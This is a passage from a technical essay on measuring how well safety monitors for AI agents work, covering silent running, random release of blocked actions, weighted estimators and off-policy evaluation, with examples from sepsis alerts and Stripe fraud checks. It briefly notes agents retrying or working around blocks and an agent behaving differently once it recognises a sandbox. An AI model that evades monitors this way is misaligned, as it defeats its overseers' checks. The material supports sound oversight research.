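which could be anywhere from 4% (k = 0 and j = 100) to 99% (k = 400 and j = 0). The present monitor's recall has the same denominator, with k + j on top. The candidate therefore catches more harm exactly when j is less than 4. Both monitors flag 500 actions, so the same condition decides which has the higher precision.

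To choose between the two monitors, the evaluator needs outcomes only for the 100 blocked actions on which the monitors disagree, not for all 500. If harm were spread evenly over the blocked actions, 20 of those 100 would be harmful and replacing the current monitor would be a mistake. A good candidate would presumably let through the safer actions, but the evaluator can't confirm from the log that this one does.

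The candidate flags 80% of what the present monitor blocks, but this agreement is not evidence of accuracy either, because the two may share the same errors if developers trained both on the same examples. Comparing their recall on known harms is even more misleading, because the list of confirmed harms excludes every harmful action the present monitor caught. The log contains 10 confirmed harms, of which the candidate flags 4, a recall of 40%. The present monitor flagged none, but its recall on this list would be 0% however many harmful actions it had caught.

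A weaker version of this bias may affect clinical trials. Tweedy and colleagues ran their model silently for 90 days at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia, while staff continued to use an automatic warning tool and their twice-daily meetings. The hospital recorded 99 emergencies that counted for the trial, such as cardiac arrests and unplanned intubations. The silent model had warned of 73% of them between 1 and 24 hours ahead, compared with 39% for the existing tool and 23% for the meetings. But if a warning from the existing tool led staff to prevent an emergency, that success would not be among the 99. The silent model's warnings couldn't prevent emergencies because staff didn't see them, so its real lead is probably smaller than these figures show. The lead is unlikely to disappear, because doctors can't prevent most emergencies as reliably as software can block a command.

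### When treatment distorts the measured accuracy

Doctors' suspicions also helped a hospital model that warns of sepsis. Doctors who suspect sepsis order blood cultures or give antibiotics before they have a firm diagnosis, and those orders go into the records that a prediction model uses. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the effect on the Epic Sepsis Model, which many US hospitals use. The model scores every patient every 20 minutes, and at the University of Michigan's hospital a score of 6 or more out of 100 triggered an alert.

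Kamran and colleagues used records of 77,582 hospital stays, including 3,766 with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors had ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria. The researchers then measured the model's accuracy three times, each time with an earlier cut-off for the scores they counted. The AUROC in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

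| Scores counted | AUROC | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of treatment, if earlier | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model seems to catch nearly four in five cases, but it flagged only one in five before the doctors had acted. Antibiotics were among its inputs, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment, when an alert would give the doctor no new information.

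Treatment clues don't explain the whole decline, because less information is available about a patient early in a stay. Patients had a median of 22 orders on record at the first sign of treatment, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. The researchers therefore built a simple model that did not use doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell between the last two cut-offs, from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. Much of the Epic model's fall is thus due to the difficulty of predicting early, and its additional loss suggests that it relied on doctors.

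A better design can reduce the problem. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version of Epic's model at four US health systems. The new version's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and fell only slightly, to 0.80 to 0.90, when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors showed signs of suspecting sepsis.

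A candidate monitor can pick up clues from the present one in the same way. If the agent receives the message "command blocked" and mentions it in its next step, a candidate that reads that step may flag the agent only because an earlier command was blocked. The candidate's agreement with the present monitor then looks like skill. The evaluator can prevent some of this by having the candidate score each action before the present monitor responds and by removing earlier block messages from the candidate's input. As in the sepsis study, the evaluator can also recalculate the results using only actions before the first block in each task.

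Treatment can also change the outcomes, making a model seem more or less accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if doctors ordered a culture and gave antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can help create the case that makes the alert look correct. The researchers acknowledge that this may have inflated the model's accuracy, although the recorded rate of sepsis did not change noticeably after the hospitals introduced the model. An AI monitor can seem more accurate than it is for a similar reason if a company investigates flagged actions more thoroughly than others and so finds more harm among them.

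The opposite error occurs when treatment works. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, point out that a model looks worse the more harm it prevents, because each patient whom an alert saves counts as a false alarm. In their simulations, the model's real accuracy stayed constant, but when its alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, measured recall was wrong by about 40% of its true value and measured precision by about 65%. The measured share of patients without an alert who stayed well remained correct, as long as the model influenced doctors only through its alerts. The corresponding reliable figure in the monitor's log is the share of executed actions that were harmless. An evaluator who recorded all 500 blocked actions as harmless, because no harm followed, would give the monitor a precision of zero.

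Running every model silently would avoid these errors. Wong and colleagues say this would have been ideal but was not feasible because the hospitals relied on the models for patient care. Instead, the new version sent the alerts while the old one ran silently.

### What silent running cannot show

A silent control never blocks anything, so nobody reacts to it. Tweedy and colleagues list this among the limitations of their trial, which could not show how the alerts would fit into the staff's work or what the staff would think of them. The limitation is greater for AI agents, because a blocked agent usually tries something else within seconds. In shadow deployment the agent is never blocked, so the log contains none of the retries, workarounds or abandoned tasks that a block might cause.

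The candidate's apparent gain of 4 harms averted therefore assumes that a blocked agent stops. If two of the four agents would have reached the same result by another route, the gain falls to 2 and the time lost per harm averted doubles to four hours. The estimate of five minutes per needless block is also a guess until the candidate is live. Some users may approve the action at once, while others may give up on the task or move it to a tool without a monitor.

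Counting flags also becomes less reliable as a task continues. Suppose the silent candidate flags steps 12, 15 and 20 of a task. Had it been live, it would have blocked step 12, and the agent might never have proposed the other two. The current monitor also affects the candidate's log, because some of the actions that both monitors flag are retries after the current monitor blocked an earlier action. If the candidate would have allowed that earlier action, the retries would not have occurred had the candidate been live.

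The company can measure these reactions by making the candidate live on a random half of tasks and leaving it silent on the rest, while the present monitor stays active on all of them. Tasks in which the candidate flags something are alike in both halves until the first flag. If the evaluator compares outcomes for each whole task, from the first flag until seven days after the task ends, the difference includes any harm done by another route and any work that users abandoned. It does not include the effects of what users learn over months, such as how to word a request so that the monitor allows it.

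## Letting a random few blocked cases through

A silent month would let the company learn how many of its blocks were justified, but it would also allow every harm that the monitor would have prevented. Random release allows fewer of these harms because the monitor stays on and the software lets through only a small, randomly chosen share of the cases it would otherwise block. Every kind of blocked case then has some chance of running, so positivity holds. Ignorability also holds, because the random choice does not depend on whether a case is harmful.

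### How Stripe measures the fraud it stops

Manapat explains the method with a hypothetical example of a million card payments. Stripe's model gives each payment a fraud score, and Stripe blocks those that score above 50, except for a random 5% of them, which it lets through. It then waits to see whether the cardholders dispute those payments.

| | Payments | Outcomes known | Fraudulent among these |
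|---|---|---|---|
| Score below 50 | 900,000 | 900,000 | 10,000 |
| Score above 50 | 100,000 | 5,000 | 4,000 |

The model's precision is 80%, because 4,000 of the 5,000 released payments were fraudulent. To estimate recall, Stripe counts each released payment 20 times, since it released one in 20. The model therefore flagged about 80,000 frauds and missed 10,000, a recall of 89%.

Stripe also needed the released payments to train new models. In Manapat's account, a fraud model trained on one year's payments did well, but a year later the same procedure produced a much worse one. The old model had blocked much of the fraud, so the new one had few examples of it to learn from. Manapat says changes in fraudsters' tactics do not explain so large a drop. In *Train, Evaluate, Repeat*, a talk about the same system, Senthil Nathan warned that new models trained this way would "forget" how to detect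 the fraud that Stripe was already blocking. Stripe therefore also gives each released payment a weight of 20 in training.

### The weighted estimate and its error

Statisticians call this inverse-propensity weighting, because each released case counts as one over its probability of release. For a blocked action i, let Y_i stand for Y(allow), which is 1 if the action would do harm when run. Let p_i be the probability of release, and let R_i be 1 if the software releases the action and 0 if it does not. The estimated number of harmful blocked actions is

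Ĥ = Σ R_i Y_i / p_i.

Actions that stay blocked add nothing to the sum, so the evaluator doesn't need their outcomes. A harmful action is let through with probability p_i and then adds 1/p_i, so it adds 1 on average. On average, the estimate therefore equals H, the true number of harmful blocked actions.

If the company in the running example releases each of its 500 blocked actions independently with probability p = 5%, about 25 run and about 5 of them do harm. The estimate is then 5/0.05 = 100 harmful actions, which is correct, but a different random draw could easily have given a different number. Each of the 100 harmful actions adds (1 − p)/p = 19 to the variance of the estimate. The total variance is therefore 1,900, and the standard error is √1,900, or about 44.

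The evaluator doesn't know H but can estimate the variance from the released harms. Each contributes (1 − p)/p², or 380, so five give a variance of 1,900 again. Manapat suggests bootstrapping, in which the evaluator draws a new sample of the same size from the logged cases, allowing repeats, recalculates the result, and repeats this a thousand times. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the estimate is. Both methods give only a rough measure of uncertainty when there are just five harms.

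In about 97% of months, between 1 and 9 of the released actions would do harm, giving an estimate between 20 and 180. Estimated precision would then be between 4% and 36%, and estimated recall between 67% and 95%. These ranges are wide, but narrower than the 0% to 100% and 0% to 98% possible without any releases. The evaluator can improve the estimate slightly by using the actual number of releases rather than the expected number. If the software releases 30 actions and 6 do harm, the formula gives 120, but applying the harmful share of 6/30 to all 500 blocked actions gives 100. This adjustment reduces the standard error from 44 to 39.

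Retries make the error larger. Manapat points out that a fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Stripe should make one draw for a whole payment session. Suppose, as before, that all 100 harmful blocked actions came from 20 agents that each tried the same action five times. With a separate draw for each attempt, an agent has a 23% chance of getting at least one through, so four or five of the 20 tasks would end in harm. With one draw per task, about one would. This estimate would still average 20 harmful tasks, but with a standard error of 19.

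### The price of information

Dividing the standard error by H gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p) / (pH)).

The product pH is the expected number of harms that the company lets through. When p is small, the relative error is close to 1/√(pH), so the company has to let through about 100 harms to get an error of 10%, and about 400 to get 5%. The next table shows what a 10% error requires for companies of different sizes.

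| Harmful blocked cases | Release probability needed | Harms let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 1,000 | 9% | 91 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 99 |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A large company therefore lets through about the same number of harms as a medium-sized one, but they are a much smaller share of what its control prevents. This is one reason the method suits card fraud. According to Stripe's *How we built it*, about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, and Stripe handles billions of payments. A billion payments would include about a million frauds, so another 100 would hardly matter. The losses are also in money, which makes them easy to budget for and often possible to repay. Manapat imagines a risk team that allows $10,000 of deliberate fraud a month. If the average fraud cost $100, that budget would cover 100 frauds, enough for an estimate with an error of about 10%.

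Lenders can get the same information by approving some applications at random, though this costs more. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) used data from Monedo, a company that made small loans in Spain and approved 1,967 applications at random. About 1,300 of these loans (66%) went at least three months into arrears, compared with 39% of the loans Monedo had approved in the usual way. The random sample showed that testing a credit model only on normally approved customers misjudged its AUROC by about 0.12, enough to make a mediocre model look good.

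A random sample describes only the population it came from, and Monedo's apparently came from a different mix of applicants than the rest of the data. The other records cover 39,579 approved applications and 18,047 rejected ones. Even if every rejected applicant in those records would have defaulted, the overall default rate would be only 58%, compared with 66% in the random sample. Kozodoi and colleagues put Monedo's historical approval rate at 20% to 40%. At those rates, the overall default rate could reach 66% if roughly three quarters or more of the rejected applicants would have defaulted. Similarly, a result from agent actions released in May may not hold in June, when the agents may be doing different work.

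Evaluators cannot use random release for catastrophic harm. Suppose a control stops one disastrous action a year and the company lets a random 5% of blocked actions through. In 95% of years the disaster stays blocked, and the evaluator estimates that the control prevented nothing. In the other 5% the disaster happens, and the evaluator estimates that 20 would have happened without the control. Neither estimate is useful, because the true number is one.

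One very large harm can also make an estimate of total losses badly wrong. Suppose 99 of the 100 harmful blocked actions would cost $1,000 each and the last would cost $10 million, for a true total of about $10.1 million. At a 5% release rate, the estimate would usually be about $100,000, but if the software released the $10 million action, the estimate would be about $200 million.

### Ways to lower the price

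**Releasing fewer of the riskiest cases.** Stripe lets through a larger share of the payments that score just above its blocking threshold and very few of those with the highest scores. Suppose the monitor blocks 300 actions that score between 0.80 and 0.90, 20 of them harmful, and 200 that score higher, 80 of them harmful. The table compares three ways of releasing them.

| Share released | Harms let through | Standard error, all blocks (100 harmful) | Standard error, scores 0.80 to 0.90 (20 harmful) |
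|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of all blocks | 5 | 44 | 19 |
| 2.8% of all blocks | 2.8 | 59 | 26 |
| 10% up to 0.90 and 1% above | 2.8 | 90 | 13 |

The uneven plan halves the error near the threshold for the same number of harms, but it makes the overall estimate worse. It therefore suits a company deciding whether to raise its threshold to 0.90, but not one that wants to know how much harm the monitor prevents in total.

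The company can reduce the overall error if it has good predictions of harm. In *Active Statistical Inference*, Zrnic and Candès (2024) collect outcomes mainly where a model is uncertain and rely on its predictions where it is confident. For the monitor, the evaluator would add up the predicted probabilities of harm for all 500 blocked actions and use the released ones to correct the total. If the predictions are accurate, the error is smallest for a given number of harms when each action's chance of release is proportional to √(1 − q), where q is its predicted probability of harm. An action with a 99% chance of doing harm would then run a tenth as often as one that is almost certainly harmless. Manapat says Stripe's real release curve is much flatter than the one in the talk.

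Very small release probabilities create very large weights, so a payment released with a probability of 1 in 10,000 counts as 10,000 payments. When Stripe tracked its precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window, the figures jumped whenever a payment with a very large weight entered or left the window. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) finds that poor estimates of uncertainty cause a similar problem, and reduces it by mixing the uneven probabilities with uniform ones. Even so, the evaluator learns little about the highest-scoring actions, because so few of them run.

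The company could randomly release only blocked actions that it can undo, such as file deletions that it can reverse from a backup, and keep blocking emails to customers. Suppose 350 of the 500 blocked actions are reversible and 40 of those are harmful, while 60 of the other 150 are harmful. The releases would give a fair estimate of the 40 but no information about the 60. An evaluator who applied the 11% harm rate of the reversible actions to all 500 would expect 57 harmful actions instead of 100.

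The software can run the blocked action in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the system. The evaluator can then see which files the action deletes, but not whether anybody needed them or how a customer would have reacted to an email. An agent that recognises the sandbox may also behave differently in it.

A human reviewer who watches the released actions and can halt them will prevent some of the harm, but each halt hides an outcome. If the reviewer halts 4 of the 5 harmful actions, the log shows only one harm, and the estimated number of harms falls from 100 to 20. The evaluator can count the 4 halts as harms, but then the result depends partly on the reviewer's judgement that those actions would have caused harm. Reviewers may also be too slow to stop an agent that can empty a folder in a second.

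The company could stop the releases early, after the third harm. This would limit the damage, but an estimate based on three harms has a relative error of nearly 60%. Harm may also take up to seven days to appear. At 25 releases a month, about six more actions would run in that week, and one of them would probably do harm.

The rule for ending the releases also affects the estimate of precision. Suppose the company stops at the third harm, which comes on the 15th release. Precision appears to be 3/15, or 20%, but this method tends to overstate it because the run always ends on a harm. The evaluator can correct for this by leaving out the last release, which gives 2/14, or 14%. The company should set the rule in advance, since a manager who can stop at any time may do so when the figures look good.

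### Who bears the released harm

The company that learns from a release may not be the one that loses money on it. Stripe's *Transaction risk prevention*, a guide for businesses that use its fraud tools, says that Stripe changes the reported risk score for "a small subset of payments" to measure its models and collect training data. The guide also makes businesses "ultimately responsible" for the payments they accept, including fraudulent ones. A shop could lose money on a payment that would have looked riskier without Stripe's change. Stripe could reimburse such losses from a fixed budget, which would also give it a reason to limit releases.

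Letting blocked cases through can cause harms that money cannot fully repay. In 2019 Facebook measured one of its safety controls by switching it off for about 2% of users. The control limited how many people saw posts that probably broke the rules or came close to doing so. TIME's *Why Some People See More Disturbing Content on Facebook Than Others* (2021), based on leaked documents, reports that 11% of users in the study saw posts marked as disturbing every day, and 39% saw posts that could be considered hateful. A spokesperson defended such tests as standard practice and said they help Facebook build better tools.

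Random selection may still harm some people more than others, even though everyone has the same chance of being chosen. Facebook's own research found that Black, elderly and low-income users were among those most harmed by disturbing content, and that users with weaker digital skills were less able to hide or report such posts. A company that lets randomly chosen blocked agent actions through should check whose data and accounts those actions affect.

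A post published by Harvard's Petrie-Flom Center (2015) defends running some experiments without consent. It argues that people object to experiments but accept untested policies that powerful organisations impose on everyone, which it calls the "A/B illusion". The monitor is such a policy, and nobody agreed to its 400 needless blocks either. The argument is strongest when nobody knows whether a control does more good than harm, and weaker when the company expects one in five released actions to hurt someone who gains nothing from the test.

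The company can seek consent by limiting the released actions to those of its own staff or of customers who volunteer. However, volunteers may use agents for safer work than other customers do, so the estimate would apply only to volunteers. Volunteers also cannot consent for other people whose records the agent might leak.

### Attackers who keep trying

Random release gives attackers a reason to try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of release, someone who repeats a blocked request 14 times has a better than even chance of getting it through. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, show that this weakness affects randomised defences in general and disappears if the defence reuses the same random draw. For the monitor, the company could make one secret draw per account each month. A draw tied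 to the exact wording of a request would be weaker, because an attacker could get a new one by changing a word. Attackers could still open more accounts, and an attacker whose account was selected could do damage all month unless the company also limited releases per account.

Even a control that detects every attack may fail to deter attackers if it releases too many of them. Manapat says that stolen card numbers sell for about $5 to $20 and that a thief might resell goods for half their price. Suppose a thief pays $10 for a card number and tries to buy a $1,000 television. If Stripe released 5% of blocked payments, the attempt would bring in $25 on average and be profitable even if the model flagged every fraud. At a release rate of 1%, it would bring in $5 and lose money. Stripe should therefore release expensive purchases less often than cheap ones, and keep the exact rates secret.

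## Judging a different rule from old logs: off-policy evaluation

Random releases show how well the present monitor works, but the company may also want to know how much harm a different rule would have allowed. Off-policy evaluation uses data collected under one decision rule, or policy, to estimate how another would perform. The logging policy is the rule in use when the data was collected, and the target policy is the rule being evaluated. In the running example, the logging policy blocks actions that score 0.80 or above, and the target policy could be a threshold of 0.70 or 0.90, or a new monitor.

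### A stricter threshold and a looser one

Suppose 600 of the executed actions scored between 0.70 and 0.80, and 4 of them did harm. A threshold of 0.70 would have blocked all 600, reducing the month's harms from 10 to 6 but adding 596 needless blocks. At five minutes each, these would take about 50 hours, or more than 12 hours per harm averted, well over the company's limit of two. Four is a small count, so the expected number of harms could be anywhere from about 1 to 10, but even 10 would mean almost five hours per harm averted. The evaluator needs no random releases for this calculation, because the present monitor let all 600 actions run.

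A threshold of 0.90 would release the 300 blocked actions that score between 0.80 and 0.90. An ordinary log has no outcomes for them, so total harm under the looser rule could be anywhere from 10 to 310. If the company releases a random 10% of this group, on average 30 of the actions run and 2 do harm. Each harm counts as 10 because only a tenth of the group was released, so the estimate is 20 extra harms and a total of 30, which is correct. The looser rule would avoid 280 needless blocks, saving about 70 minutes of work per extra harm. That is less than two hours, so the company should keep its present threshold.

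One month of releases could easily lead to the wrong choice. The looser rule is better only if fewer than 12 of the 300 actions are harmful. In 39% of months, at most one harmful action would run, so the estimate would be 0 or 10 and would wrongly favor the looser rule. Pooling six months of releases reduces this risk to about 8%, provided that the agents' work stays the same.

Pinterest's engineers choose a threshold in a similar way. *Deep-learning Causal Retrieval Optimization for Efficient e-commerce Distribution in Pinterest* (2026) describes a model that decides whether a user's request should trigger a search for shopping content. For a randomised group of requests, the system triggers the search for some and not others. The engineers replay each candidate threshold on this group and keep only the requests where its decision matches the system's. They can test both stricter and looser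 thresholds because the data contain both decisions. The method assumes that one request doesn't affect another, which would not hold for an agent that retries after a block.

Which actions to release depends on which rules the company might consider later. If it might consider any rule, every kind of action needs some chance of running. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) shows that choosing decisions uniformly at random gives the smallest worst-case error in this case, but the estimates can still be very noisy and the system will make many bad decisions. A company considering only a threshold of 0.90 can keep blocking the 200 actions that score above it.

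### Three ways to calculate the answer

Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, compare three standard estimators. For the monitor, p_i is again the probability that action i runs under the old rule, R_i shows whether it ran, and Y_i shows whether it would do harm when run. Let e_i be 1 if the new rule would let the action run and 0 if it would block it. Finally, m_i is a model's prediction of the probability of harm. If blocked actions do no harm, the estimates of total harm under the new rule are

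inverse-propensity: Σ e_i R_i Y_i / p_i

outcome-model: Σ e_i m_i

doubly robust: Σ e_i [m_i + R_i (Y_i − m_i) / p_i].

The inverse-propensity estimator applies the weighting from the previous section to the actions that the new rule would allow. The outcome-model estimator adds up predictions and does not use the releases. The doubly robust estimator uses the actions that ran to correct those predictions.

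The next table applies all three methods to six blocked actions that the new rule would allow. The software released each action with a probability of one half, and A, C and E ran. C and F are harmful, but the evaluator can see only C's harm.

| Action | Predicted harm | Outcome | Inverse-propensity | Outcome-model | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | Harmless | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 |
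| B | 0.1 | Not seen | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.5 | Harmful | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 + 1.0 = 1.5 |
| D | 0.1 | Not seen | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| E | 0.2 | Harmless | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 |
| F | 0.5 | Not seen | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.9 |

The true total is 2. The inverse-propensity estimate equals it here only by luck. It would have been 4 if C and F had both run, and 0 if neither had. It is correct on average, with a standard error of 1.4. The doubly robust estimate is also correct on average, with a standard error of 0.75. The outcome-model estimate is 1.5 whichever actions run, so releasing more actions would not correct it.

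Dudík and colleagues found the same pattern in nine public classification datasets. They kept the result of one randomly chosen label for each example and hid the others, which gave them a partial log with a known right answer. Over 500 repetitions, the outcome-model estimates had by far the largest bias. The other two estimators were unbiased, and the doubly robust one had the smaller error.

The improvement is smaller when harm is rare and difficult to predict. For example, 10% of the 300 actions that score between 0.80 and 0.90 are released, and the inverse-propensity estimate of the harm from all 300 has a standard error of 13. If a model correctly gives 30 of these actions a 50% chance of doing harm and the rest a chance of about 2%, the doubly robust estimate still has a standard error of about 11.

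### When the doubly robust estimate is protected

The name "doubly robust" refers to the estimator's two chances of being right. If either the propensities or the predictions are correct, the estimate is correct on average. Dudík and colleagues show that its bias is the average of a product:

(1 − true propensity / assumed propensity) × (predicted harm − true probability of harm).

Suppose a bug causes the software to release 8% of the 300 actions while the log records 10%, and the model's predictions are 5 percentage points too high. On average, the outcome-model estimate is too high by 15 harms and the inverse-propensity estimate is too low by 4. The doubly robust estimate is too high by only 3, because 0.2 × 0.05 × 300 = 3. If the predictions were 10 points too high, its error would be 6, which is larger than the inverse-propensity estimate's error of 4, so the evaluator would do better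 to use the weights alone.

The protection is therefore reliable when the software makes the random draw and logs the right probability. Poor predictions then add noise but no bias. The protection is much weaker when human reviewers decide which actions run, because the evaluator has to estimate the propensities as well as the harm. *Demystifying Double Robustness* (2008) argues that two wrong models are not necessarily better than one.

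When both models are wrong, a doubly robust estimate can be even worse than either simpler estimate alone. Testa, Chiaromonte and Roeder (2025), in *Rescuing double robustness*, call this "double fragility". They simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each. When one of the two models was right, the doubly robust estimate was close to the truth. When both were wrong, its bias was considerably larger than that of either simpler estimator. Their remedy limits the correction so that the result always lies between the two simpler estimates. If weighting gives 40 harms and the outcome model gives 15, a doubly robust estimate of 70 becomes 40. But if the true number is 5, all of these estimates are still too high.

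The evaluator also has to set aside separate data for the estimate. Dudík and colleagues assume that the outcome model learns from other cases. *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) adds that the target rule must not depend on the cases used in the estimate either. If the company chooses a threshold of 0.87 because none of the released actions below 0.87 did harm, testing it on the same releases will make it look safer than it is. The company should choose the threshold with one month's releases and test it with the next month's.

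### Decisions the old rule never made

All the calculations for the looser rule so far rely on random releases. A log without them has deficient support, meaning that some decisions had a probability of zero. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that weighting then leaves out whatever those decisions would have caused. In the running example, none of the 300 actions between 0.80 and 0.90 ran, so they add nothing to the sum. The estimate for a threshold of 0.90 is therefore 10 harms, the same as for the present rule. The estimate for switching the monitor off is also 10, but the true figure is 110.

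More data doesn't help. In one of the paper's examples, outcomes range from −1 to 0, and a good rule averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. The bad rule makes 60% of its decisions where the log has no data. If each of those decisions has an outcome of −1, together they contribute −0.6 to the bad rule's average, and the log captures only the remaining −0.1. The two rules therefore look equally good, however long the log is.

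The direction of the error depends on how the evaluator scores outcomes, because weighting gives every unseen action a score of zero. When Sachdeva and colleagues scored outcomes from 0 to 1, zero was the worst possible score and the method was cautious. When they used a scale from −1 to 0 instead, zero was the best score and the method did much worse. Counting harms has the same problem, because it treats every unseen action as harmless.

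The weights can reveal the gap. Each weight is the new rule's probability of a logged decision divided by the old rule's, and with full support the weights average 1. For a threshold of 0.90 they average 0.997. The 300 actions account for the missing 0.3%, but they would do twice as much harm as all the actions that ran.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. One restricts a new rule to decisions that the old rule sometimes made. A new monitor could then block additional actions but could not allow any that the present one blocks, so all 400 needless blocks would continue. The company would also have to keep the old monitor running to know which actions it would have blocked. This remedy did poorly in the researchers' tests, probably because it often ruled out the best option.

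Another remedy is to extrapolate by filling in a value for each unseen decision. A cautious evaluator would use the worst value and count all 300 blocked actions as harmful. One who trusts a model would use its predictions, but the model has learned only from executed actions. Between 0.70 and 0.80, 4 of 600 actions did harm. A model that applied this rate to the 300 blocked actions would predict 2 harms instead of 20. The doubly robust estimator would give the same answer as the model for these 300, because it has no released actions to correct the predictions with. When the researchers gave their regression model fewer input features, the methods that relied on it became substantially worse.

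Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, extrapolate more carefully. They estimate what the log supports and give a range for the rest, based on an assumed limit on how quickly the outcome can change with the score. Suppose the probability of harm is 0.7% at a score of 0.80 and rises by at most 2 percentage points for each 0.01 of score. If the 300 actions are spread evenly between scores of 0.80 and 0.90, they would cause at most about 32 harms on average. The evaluator has to choose the 2-point limit from knowledge of the system, because the log cannot confirm it.

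| Method for the 300 unseen actions | Estimated total harm at a threshold of 0.90 |
|---|---|
| Weighting without releases | 10 |
| Model trained on executed actions | 12 |
| Limit on how fast harm can rise | 10 to 42 |
| Worst case | 310 |
| True value | 30 |

Sachdeva and colleagues recommend restricting the policies by considering only rules that make a limited share of unseen decisions. The company could require that a new monitor release no more than 50 actions a month that the present one would block, so that harm could rise by at most 50 incidents a month. In tests on image labels and card-fraud data, this approach was at least competitive with the others and needed no outcome model. But those tests measured how well the learned rules performed, with a fixed best and worst score for each decision. Limiting the number of released actions does not limit how much damage one of them can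 do. Restricting the actions or the policies also means abandoning the original rule. *DOLCE* (2025) makes this point about related methods, which change the target rule to fit the data and so answer a different question from the evaluator's original one.

Cases near the threshold provide some evidence even without releases. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (Narita, Okumura and colleagues, 2023) compares cases just on either side of a fixed boundary. The researchers applied this method to the online marketplace Mercari, which used a fixed rule to decide who got a coupon. They predicted that offering the coupon to more customers would bring in more than it cost. For the monitor, actions scoring 0.79 are a fair guide to those scoring 0.81, so the method suits a small change in the threshold. For larger changes, Narita and colleagues assume that a decision has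 the same effect on everyone. That assumption fits a monitor poorly, because its score is meant to separate harmful actions from harmless ones.

Randomness in the monitor's own scores could also help. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) uses the natural variation in users' clicks to compensate for a fixed rule. An AI monitor may score the same action 0.79 on one run and 0.81 on the next, so chance decides whether some actions near the threshold are released. The evaluator could run the monitor many times on the stored action to estimate its probability of release. This would not help with an action that scores about 0.95 every time, because that action would never be released.

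*Beyond IPS* (2026), a study of advertising systems that don't log propensities, finds a similar limit. With enough data and a sound model, the only remaining error comes from cases with little or no support. The paper uses the size of that error to decide when old logs are enough and when engineers need a live test, which for a looser monitor is a random release.

### From single actions to whole runs

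The calculation for the stricter threshold assumed that a block ends the run. If the agent can continue after a block, old logs don't show how it would react to the new blocks, which is the same limit that silent running has.

Weights also grow quickly when a run has several flagged steps. Suppose the monitor flags three steps and releases each independently with 5% probability. The chance that all three go ahead is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so an uninterrupted run has a weight of 8,000. If the software instead makes one draw at the start and exempts the whole run with 5% probability, an exempted run has a weight of 20.

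The next table compares the two methods for a month with 100 such runs, 20 of which would end in harm if all three steps went ahead.

| | Separate draw for each step | One draw for the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of an uninterrupted run | 8,000 | 20 |
| Uninterrupted runs | One in about 7 years | 5 a month |
| Harms let through | One in about 33 years | 1 a month |
| Standard error of the monthly estimate (true value 20) | 400 | 19 |

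Exempting whole runs gives a usable estimate because it exposes the company to 400 times as much of this harm. It also lets through any fourth or fifth dangerous step the agent takes. The company could keep a few absolute blocks during exempt runs, such as a block on deleting customer databases. The estimate would then apply to a rule that keeps those blocks and drops the rest of the monitor.

*Using Options and Covariance Testing for Long Horizon Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (Guo, Thomas and Brunskill, 2017) proves that the squared error of such estimates can grow in proportion to 2^H, where H is the number of decisions in a run. If the rule decides once for each block of J steps, the worst case falls to 2^(H/J). For a 40-step run, deciding once every ten steps reduces this factor from 2^40, about a trillion, to 2^4, or 16. In the paper's simulation of a taxi on a small grid, choosing several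 moves at once reduced the error about tenfold. For the monitor, only the flagged steps add to the weight, because every other step would run under either rule, so a long run with one flag is no harder to evaluate than a short one.

An evaluator can also weight each harm only by the decisions that came before it. Harm at the second flagged step would then have a weight of 400 instead of 8,000. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (Liu, Bacon and Brunskill, 2019) shows that this does not always reduce the variance, and gives conditions under which it does, sometimes by an exponential factor.

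### Replacing the language model itself

The problem is much harder if the company replaces the agent instead of the monitor. A new language model changes the probability of every action at every step, so every step contributes to the weight. Many companies also use models through a service that doesn't reveal these probabilities. Researchers have recently tried two ways to avoid using the weights.

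In *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) train a world model, a simulator that predicts how an environment will respond to an agent, using only the old agent's logs. The new agent then interacts with the world model, which generates an observation after each action. Another part of the system predicts the reward at each step. The new agent's estimated performance is its average total predicted reward over many simulated runs.

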